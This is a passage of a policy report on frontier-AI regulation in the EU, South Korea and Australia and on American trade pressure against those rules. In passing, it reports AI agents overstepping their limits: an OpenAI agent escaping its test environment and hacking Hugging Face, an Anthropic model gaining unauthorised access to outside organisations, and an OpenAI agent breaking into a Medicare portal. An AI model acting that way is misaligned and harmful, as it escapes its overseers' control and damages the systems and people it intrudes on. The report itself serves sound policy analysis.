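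In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, urging them not to adopt the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). In the letter, the Mission called the code "excessively burdensome", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. PYMNTS reported that the Mission also asked the EU to pause the AI Act's phased introduction until it had addressed American concerns.

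The US Mission's letter is the most direct American objection so far to European rules on frontier models. It opposed transparency, risk-reduction and copyright standards that developers would have to follow. Published accounts of the letter mention no tariff or other penalty. A leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

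The Commission missed its target of 2 May and published the code on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text came closer to supporting innovation than the first version, but that the code and the AI Act still risked slowing the development and release of AI in Europe.

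The signatures weaken the American government's case. Most of the leading American developers signed a code that their own government had asked Europe not to adopt, although they had a practical reason to do so, since the legal duties were about to begin anyway. An EU official had said in May that American companies' attitude to the code had not changed with the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

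### Who wanted the changes

In this period, the EU weakened a draft of the code, published the code late and delayed its rules for high-risk AI. Critics have blamed American pressure for each change, and the evidence differs for each.

The drafters weakened the code before the US Mission's letter became public. In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the latest draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to deal with several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. There is better evidence for the companies' influence than for the administration's. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, had concluded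 that large technology firms pressed the Commission to dilute the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Such lobbying is common in Brussels and does not depend on government threats.

The evidence is mixed on whether the American letter delayed the code. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* lists the letter alongside an intense lobbying campaign and wider criticism of the text, which publishers were also unhappy with. The letter arrived only weeks before the deadline and may have added to the delay, but the Commission still published the code before the legal duties began.

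Europeans were the main force behind the delay to the high-risk rules. In June 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, called for a pause in the AI Act, and the following month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The official explanation, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to set up their supervisory systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had already raised both problems in September 2025, while she still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

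American pressure may have contributed to the delay. The US Mission had asked for a pause, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was considering delays under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. But the final amendments would be a strange concession to Washington, because they postponed rules that affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers but left the rules for frontier models, which mostly affect American developers, on schedule. They also expanded the AI Office's authority and did not stop the EU from gaining a right to examine models, if that was the administration's aim.

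The EU had an advantage over a government starting now because it adopted the AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Keeping its power to access AI models therefore required no new decision. To remove that power, the Commission would have had to propose a change and persuade both the European Parliament and the member states, in public.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the regulator. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

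In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

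OpenAI and Anthropic later received formal requests after the AI Office considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen confirmed on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, again without naming companies.

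These requests fall under Article 91 and are not demands for access. They bring the AI Office closer to demanding access, because an inadequate formal answer would give it grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. An alert from the Scientific Panel could also lead to an evaluation. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

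Both incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and some lawyers argue that the exception for research and development exempts such tests from the AI Act. If they are right, the Commission cannot compel access to a model until the developer puts it on the market, after the most useful period for testing has passed. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission could evaluate models before release. No court has settled the matter. Developers would find it harder to invoke the exception for a model that was already on sale when it escaped.

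Commission officials have still sounded confident. In September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

### Access to the restricted models of 2026

The EU gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the most closely guarded American models of 2026, by negotiation. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and since June Anthropic had made it available only to approved partners. On 10 September the Commission announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

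Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported. ENISA still could not use Mythos 5.1, the newer version, which Anthropic had also withheld from British testers before its launch. American export controls, which took Mythos 5 offline everywhere in June, may explain part of the delay. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, complained that month in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for access.

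The Commission had held its compulsory powers for more than five weeks when it announced the access, yet Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Legal limits may have encouraged negotiation. The AI Act gives the power to demand access to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA, and it was unclear whether a model available only to selected partners was on the European market. The new powers may still have helped. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in June that access would "become mandatory" in August where necessary, so Anthropic knew that refusal could soon have consequences.

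The US government does not appear to have objected publicly to the information requests or to ENISA's tests. It had less reason to object than it did in the dispute over Google. The AI Office had asked for documents rather than weights and had fined no one, and the incidents behind the October requests had alarmed people in Washington too. By then CAISI also had testing agreements with five American developers. It is still unknown how the US government would react to a compulsory demand for an unreleased model, or to a large fine for refusing one.

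Limited staff may delay that test. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June, including just over 40 in its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Access would not settle every question either. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to explain those choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

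### What a smaller state could copy

Britain, Canada or Australia could copy most of the legal design. A computing threshold treats companies of every nationality alike and exempts small firms. The regulator starts with questions and then moves to evaluation, which gives a developer several chances to cooperate before it has to pay a fine. The July 2026 rules also provide wording that other countries could reuse on the depth of access, the independence of experts and the protection of secrets. A smaller state could improve on the European version by stating clearly that its access power covers models before release, and by forbidding the removal of weights from the developer's computers.

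The state could make compliance easier for companies by asking for the risk assessments they already prepare for the EU. The US government would then find it harder to call the law a heavy new burden. The state would still need its own legal right to the documents, because the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets it obtains in its proceedings. American law also offers some support. According to CSIS, Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation of frontier models, which is more than the AI Act routinely demands, although the Trump administration also opposes such laws when US states pass them.

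The fines would be harder for a smaller country to copy. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and 1% in a smaller country. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal less than two months of its EU revenue, but three years of its revenue from the smaller country. The company would probably pay the EU's fine, but it might leave the smaller country's market rather than pay a fine there. A smaller country might do better to base the fine on local revenue, or to make access to models a condition of selling to its government.

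Open models limit what the EU and these states can do. CEPS notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights. An order to withdraw such a model from the market would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

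## South Korea's AI law and its trade deal with Washington

South Korea was the second jurisdiction after the EU to adopt a general AI law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, ten weeks after the government promised Washington not to create unnecessary barriers for American digital companies. By November, USTR had not opened a trade investigation of the law. But the law is much weaker than the EU's, so the lack of an investigation is little guide to how Washington would treat a strict one.

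### Who has safety duties

The National Assembly merged about 20 separate bills into one and passed it in December 2024 by 260 votes to one, according to Lee (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The law covers companies in Korea and abroad if their AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

Most of the duties concern how companies use AI. Providers of generative AI must tell users when they are using it and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results and keep humans in charge.

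Article 32 comes closest to regulating frontier models. The developer of a very large system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A system has these duties only if it meets all three conditions in the enforcement decree, as Kim (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

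- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as California's.

Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must also appoint a local representative, who submits their safety results and deals with the ministry. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide, the duty applies to companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea. It is the only duty specific to foreign companies, although the EU requires something similar.

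### Inspections without access to the model

The law does not expressly require developers to let officials run or test a model. Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a company it suspects of breaking the rules on labelling, safety or high-impact AI. It can demand relevant data, visit the company's premises and examine its business records, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. If it confirms a violation, it can order the company to stop.

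The ministry can investigate under Article 40 only if it suspects a breach, so it could not use the article for routine checks before release. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without such a suspicion. In a Korean investigation, an official might argue that "relevant data" includes technical details of a model or the results of the company's own tests. Korea's law also provides for an AI Safety Institute to research safety policies, standards and methods, but the institute would need a company's consent to test its model.

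The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. Google's parent company earned that much in less than two seconds in 2025. The ministry can fine companies for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying a corrective order. Companies that breach the rules on high-impact AI are fined only if they disobey such an order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). A large developer would therefore comply mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

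For at least the first year, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

### The tariff deal and the digital promise

The United States and South Korea agreed on the outline of a trade deal on 30 July 2025. It capped tariffs on Korean goods at 15%, and Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and drop its limit of 50,000 on certain American car imports. The deal did not cover digital rules. On 25 August, within hours of meeting President Lee Jae Myung at the White House, Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes and regulations, as the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers* points out.

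The digital commitment appeared in November, after the two presidents met again in Korea. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), both governments commit to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including those on network usage fees and online platforms. They also promise to make it easier to transfer data across borders.

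The fact sheet's digital commitment does not mention AI, but its list of examples is not exhaustive, and an AI model that Koreans use over the internet could count as a digital service. A law that treats all developers alike would satisfy the promise not to discriminate, but it might still break the promise about "unnecessary barriers". American officials could accept that a compulsory test was neutral but argue that Korea did not need it, especially if an American agency had already tested the model. The two governments did not define "unnecessary" or say who would decide.

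Washington can cite the promise in its arguments and use the tariff ceiling as leverage. The ceiling has remained politically important even since the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the original deal. *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role* (Lee, 2026) reports that Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said in August 2026 that he expected new Section 301 tariffs to stay within 15%.

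### The platform bill

The digital promise had its clearest effect on competition law. President Lee had campaigned on an Online Platform Act, which would have set rules in advance for how the largest platforms treat other businesses. Just after the fact sheet appeared, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government and the ruling party would probably put the bill on hold. A week later, ITIF's *The Korean Government Should Keep Its Word* (2025) urged Seoul to stop all work on the part of the plan known as the "Fairness Act". Vepa writes that the US Chamber of Commerce had also long lobbied against such legislation.

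The two governments named platform regulation in a published trade document, and the bill then stalled. This is stronger evidence of American influence than there is in most cases of regulatory chill. But Seoul has not ruled out new powers for its competition agency, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC). In October 2026, *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) was still urging Korean politicians to reconsider those powers.

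By one calculation, the Korea Fair Trade Commission's (KFTC) average penalty for American companies between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for Korean ones. Cases of abuse of a dominant position account for 87% of the penalties on American companies, and without them the ratio falls to three. A few very large fines can greatly raise an average, and the KFTC fined the American chipmaker Qualcomm about $854 million in December 2016. The remaining gap could reflect bias or the size of the American companies that operate in Korea.

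### The Coupang petition

On the day the AI Basic Act took effect, two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked USTR to investigate South Korea over its treatment of Coupang, a US-listed American company that runs South Korea's largest online shop. The firms held more than $1.5 billion of Coupang's shares. In their *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), they accused the Korean government of using a data breach as a pretext to attack a successful American company. They said more than a dozen agencies had opened investigations. The breach under investigation affected 33 million users, but the firms said the thief had downloaded data from only about 3,000 accounts.

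The investors relied on the November promise and asked for tariffs on Korean goods and restrictions on Korean services. They withdrew the petition on 9 March 2026, just as USTR's 45-day period for deciding on it ended. Greenoaks (2026) said that a case about one company had become redundant because USTR was planning broader investigations, including into discrimination against American technology companies.

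USTR opened two broad investigations that week, into excess industrial capacity and forced labour (Greenberg Traurig, *CBP Shares Update on IEEPA Refund Process*, 2026). The investors got political attention but no investigation of Korea's digital rules. They kept open a separate claim under the US-Korea free trade agreement, which allows investors to take a government to arbitration.

In April, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a congressional committee that he wanted to see "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital regulation. He said USTR had possible Section 301 actions "in draft" but did not want tariffs for their own sake, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*. His example of a good outcome was France's decision not to double its digital services tax. The example suggests he considers a draft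 case successful if the other government drops its plans before USTR files the case.

South Korea went ahead with the Coupang case and fined the company $410 million, and on 1 July a US House committee accused the country of "discriminatory attacks" on Coupang and other American firms, according to The Korea Times' *House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang* (2026). Later that month Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo went to Washington to assure Greer, members of Congress and companies including Google and Apple that Korean digital policy did not discriminate, iNews24 reported.

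In September a Seoul court let the KFTC go ahead with an inspection that Coupang had resisted because it had received no advance notice. The agency's chairman, Ju Biung-ghi, said he would enforce the law regardless of a company's nationality. By then the dispute was complicating talks on the $350 billion investment plan, according to *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (Lee, 2026).

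### Who wanted a lighter AI law?

The Korean government softened enforcement of the AI Basic Act several times before the law took effect. Most of these changes came before the trade promise, which suggests that American pressure was not their main cause.

| Date | AI law | Trade relations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ministry adds the inspection power to the bill | Before Trump's return to office |
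| April 2025 | Ministry says it may limit inspections by decree | Before the trade deal |
| 17 September 2025 | Ministry outlines exceptions to inspections and a grace period of at least a year | Trade deal has no digital terms |
| 12 November 2025 | Draft decree sets the 10^26 threshold and details the exceptions | One day before the digital promise |
| 21 January 2026 | Ministry confirms that it will investigate only in exceptional cases | Ten weeks after the promise |

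Korean companies had disliked the inspection power from the start. The ministry added it to the bill in a single day, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause*, and start-ups feared that one investigation could cripple them. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that in February 2025 people in the industry were already calling for a grace period of two or three years, longer than the one they got.

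American and international groups also commented on the law. On 29 September 2025, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* asked the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system and criticised "blunt regulatory triggers". On 2 October, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies worldwide, sent the ministry comments citing industry fears that the law would discourage innovation and investment. By then the ministry had announced the grace period and the exceptions to inspections, though companies may have lobbied it privately before that.

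In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it wanted to promote the industry rather than regulate it, and to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Officials would not inspect a company if they already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for an improper purpose. The ministry chose a threshold of 10^26 operations after considering foreign rules, citing the American figure as an example. That choice suited American developers, but it also spared Korean developers whose models fall between the European and Korean thresholds.

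Two changes came after the digital promise, or close enough to it to raise suspicion of American pressure. One was the pause in investigations, which went beyond the November draft's grace period for fines. Asia Economy reported that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had raised the idea at a National Assembly hearing on 29 October and presented it as relief for start-ups. A ruling-party lawmaker pressed for looser rules at the same hearing. Trump and Lee met that day, but American pressure is not a well-documented explanation for the pause, whereas the domestic reasons are well documented.

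The other change concerned the local representative. Under the November draft, a foreign company below the size thresholds would also have needed one if the ministry asked it for data after an incident. According to the Commerce Department, the final decree requires such a company to appoint one only after the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. American companies had more to gain from this change than Korean ones, which do not need a representative. But it affects only smaller foreign firms, because the large American developers must appoint a representative anyway.

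The National Assembly also amended the law on 30 December 2025. The changes concerned the national AI council, support for specialists and the use of AI in the public sector, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), so they are not evidence of a concession to Washington over safety duties. American pressure probably explains why the platform bill stalled, but Korean companies and a ministry whose main aim was to build a domestic industry did more than that pressure to keep the AI law light.

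Some Korean politicians have since proposed stricter rules. In August 2026 Kim Sung-won, an opposition lawmaker, introduced an amendment that would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety (Ahn 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The government's AI strategy committee decided in November to revise existing laws before writing new ones (Kim 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Any requirement to give officials access to models would therefore probably be an amendment to the AI Basic Act.

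### How much protection neutrality gives

The Commerce Department's guide treats the AI Basic Act as a routine part of doing business. It calls the law flexible, contrasts it with the "more prescriptive" European law, and advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product. American officials and politicians have talked about Coupang very differently.

Washington attacks the KFTC because its inspections are intrusive and its largest fines have fallen on American companies. The AI ministry has deferred ordinary enforcement and its maximum fine is tiny, so Washington has much less to attack. Equal treatment of Korean and foreign developers does not fully explain the difference, because the KFTC also says it ignores nationality. The first real test can come only after the grace period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. An inspection of an American developer's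 office could then lead to an argument over notice like the one Coupang has already had.

The law may also affect foreign developers more than its wording suggests. In *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Nam (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, said in August that the government should review whether its project to build Korean models can narrow the gap with frontier models. While that gap lasts, the Article 32 duties will probably fall mostly on foreign companies, which would invite the usual American complaint of discrimination.

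Another middle power could copy the Korean law and reasonably expect a mild American response. But it would get risk reports rather than access to models. Adding a right of access would not be enough on its own, because a developer could refuse to show officials an unreleased model and pay a $21,000 fine.

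## Australia's plans after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal

Australia plans to require AI developers to give access to their models for independent checks, a duty that South Korea left out of its AI law. It can justify the requirement by pointing to a breach in June 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator and penalties for developers that refuse the checks. His government expects to legislate in 2027, which gives the US government time to object before any duty begins.

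### The breach and the delay in reporting it

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the safeguards its public models usually have. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

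The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to give the server instructions through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. Albanese later called the direct implications "minor", although *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems.

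The government was angry mainly about the delay. The tabled documents make it possible to work out how much of the three months was due to the company and how much to the government.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI documented the breach by the end of this period, after a review of "billions" of agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Australia |
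| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from a Services Australia inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Neither the national cybersecurity coordinator nor Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it before Albanese's office did.

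*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, complained to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and said the company had taken "way too long". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October.

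The government also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but its later cooperation constructive. The review also criticises the government's procedures, which worked well for attacks by malicious hackers but not for an incident in which a company's own software had misbehaved.

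### Binding guardrails, proposed and dropped

The Australian government had already proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including one that would have required developers to test their models. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped its proposal for separate binding guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, lists reviews of how the law applies to AI in copyright, healthcare and medical software. In its April 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) still promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws".

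The retreat came ten months after Trump's memorandum on foreign technology rules, so it could be a case of regulatory chill. But there is a good domestic explanation, because in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked existing law for gaps. In the same period, ministers refused AI companies a copyright exception for text and data mining, which they probably would not have done if their main aim had been to please Washington.

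Albanese had shifted toward a more interventionist approach to AI before he knew of the breach. He spoke of this approach in July 2026, citing national security and the speed of the technology, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. The breach later gave ministers an example that voters could easily understand.

### American pressure on streaming, news and social media rules

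By then Americans had been complaining about Australia's digital laws for several years. Ministers had promised to make streaming services fund local productions by July 2024, but missed the deadline amid concern that the rule might breach the free trade agreement with the United States. Trump complained about such rules in February 2025. Parliament still passed the law that November, requiring large services to put at least 10% of their Australian program spending into local content.

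In 2026 Australia passed a law that may require large technology companies to pay 2.25% of their local revenue if they fail to reach deals with Australian news organisations. The charge looks much like a digital services tax, except that a company can avoid it by paying publishers. In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer named Australia among the places from which he wanted "outcomes" on digital rules.

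The sharpest exchange was over social media. On 8 September the government published a draft law that would let users opt out of the algorithms that choose which posts they see, and would fine companies up to A$109.2 million ($79 million) for not complying. White House spokesman Kush Desai responded that Trump had warned trading partners against "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion" (Jose, 2026, *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism*). A congressional committee had also called on Australia's internet regulator to testify about what the committee described as censorship of Americans.

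Ministers played down the risk. Communications Minister Anika Wells rejected the word "extortion" and said American officials had not contacted her office about the bill. Albanese said his government made policy in the national interest and that his relationship with Trump was "very good".

So far Australia has been right not to panic. By November USTR had not opened a Section 301 investigation into any of these laws. The tariffs Australia faces under Section 301 come from the forced-labour case. Worry about Washington delayed the streaming law but did not stop it.

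Australia also has less trade at stake than the other countries. It sold the United States about $16.7 billion of goods in 2024, roughly a quarter of what Britain sold, and it imports far more from the United States than it exports there. A 10% tariff on all those exports would be about $1.7 billion. Australia depends on the United States much more for defence than for trade, including for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to buy, but neither government appears to have linked defence to technology rules.

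### What Albanese announced in November

In late September the government was considering compulsory breach reporting, possibly in laws starting in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The plan Albanese announced on 10 November went considerably further. It has six standards, which would apply to "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia", in the words of Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to:

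- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

The new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break the security rules, fail to report incidents or refuse the assessments. Officials said the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Leaving penalties to a separate body might help the institute keep the working relationships with developers that voluntary testing depends on.

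Access would be mandatory, but Albanese's government has not yet settled most of the details that determine how demanding the requirement would be. The announcement did not specify a computing threshold, the depth of access, the size of the fines or whether an assessment must come before release. The government has also not said that a failed assessment would keep a model off the market.

The institute's capacity is also uncertain. The government gave it A$29.9 million when announcing it in late 2025, a small budget for a body that may have to examine every leading American model. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified testers. Britain might help, since its science department, DSIT, has announced an agreement between AISI and the Australian institute. If the two shared methods, developers might also face fewer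 duplicate tests.

The criminal law proposals are less advanced. Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, but several only ask agencies to consider a change. The changes to be considered include an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, and criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law.

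### Washington's response

American officials do not appear to have commented publicly on the November plans, and Australian ministers do not seem to have discussed the risk of trade retaliation when they announced them. The published excerpts of Trump's Shenzhen speech nine days later do not mention Australia or its bill.

Trump and Albanese had already disagreed in public in September. At the United Nations, Trump rejected calls for countries to restrain AI together and wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). Albanese said he would keep pressing for guardrails (AAP News, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*).

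OpenAI has responded mildly, saying it was studying the proposals and would work with the government on the legislation. That matters because companies are an important source of trade complaints, and OpenAI would find it awkward to ask USTR for protection from a law that its own agent helped prompt. Other developers would not have that problem, and OpenAI's position could change once it sees a draft that includes fines.

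A tax threat from Trump could also weaken the Australian plan. On 20 November he said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026). He was worried about losing investment to other countries, not about safety laws, and did not say how the tax would work. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles replied that American companies had good reason to spread their infrastructure beyond one country, and that Australia still wanted the investment.

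Australia wants these data centres partly because they would give it influence over AI developers. The rapid review advised the government to encourage frontier developers to do research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage" over them. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. A developer with expensive computers in Queensland would have more to lose by defying an Australian order than one that only sold subscriptions in Australia. If Trump's tax kept those computers in the United States, the regulator would lose much of that leverage.

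### Would a reporting duty be easier to defend?

A duty to report incidents would be easier to defend in a Section 301 case than a duty to submit models for testing before release, because it burdens American commerce less. Reporting an incident does not delay a launch, and a company can usually do it without handing over its model or source code. Testing before release may delay the launch and require access to the model.

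Australia could also cite American law to answer US objections to an incident-reporting rule. In 2022, Congress passed a law directing the federal cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's frontier model law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Australia already sets similar deadlines for its own infrastructure operators, such as power companies, so it would be asking roughly the same of OpenAI.

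The defence would weaken if the duty became too broad. The review suggested that ministers consider compulsory safety reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Developers constantly see minor misbehaviour in training, so a rule that covered all of it worldwide would burden them heavily and expose much confidential research. A duty limited to incidents that affect Australian people or systems would cover the Medicare breach and give USTR much less to object to.

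Even a carefully drafted reporting law may draw US opposition. It would need fines for companies to take it seriously, and Desai's September statement grouped fines with digital services taxes. But the White House would find it hard to describe a penalty for late notice of an attack on a health agency as extortion.

Reporting also protects people less. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours, it would have learned of the breach by about 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. But the requirement would not have prevented the attack, and it would not have helped during the first 54 days if OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

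A test before release might not have prevented the breach either. The agent was internal to OpenAI, so an assessment tied to the sale of a product in Australia could have missed it. To cover such a system, Australia would have to regulate what a company does inside its laboratories in California, and this is the kind of rule the US government would be most likely to resist. The proposed standard on security throughout development comes closest to addressing the problem, but Australia would need the company's cooperation or another government's help to check compliance.

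Ministers could reduce the trade risk by passing the reporting duty first and leaving assessments for a later law. They currently plan to put both in a bill that also covers copyright and requires data centres to use renewable energy. That gives American companies several reasons to oppose the bill and Australian negotiators several provisions to trade away, and the assessments may be the easiest to give up.

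## Trade agreement clauses on source code and algorithms

Australia can write its AI bill without breaking any commitment to the United States about source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Canada and Japan have less freedom because both have agreed not to demand the source code of American software as a condition of selling it. Since 2025, ten other trading partners have signed broader commitments.

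A clause like this can limit a testing law before any American official makes a threat. Government lawyers check a draft bill against the country's treaties, and if they find a possible breach, the trade ministry has a reason to object before the bill is public. Companies can raise the same objection during consultations. A breach would also bring the dispute under the mandatory branch of Section 301.

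### What Canada, Japan and Malaysia promised

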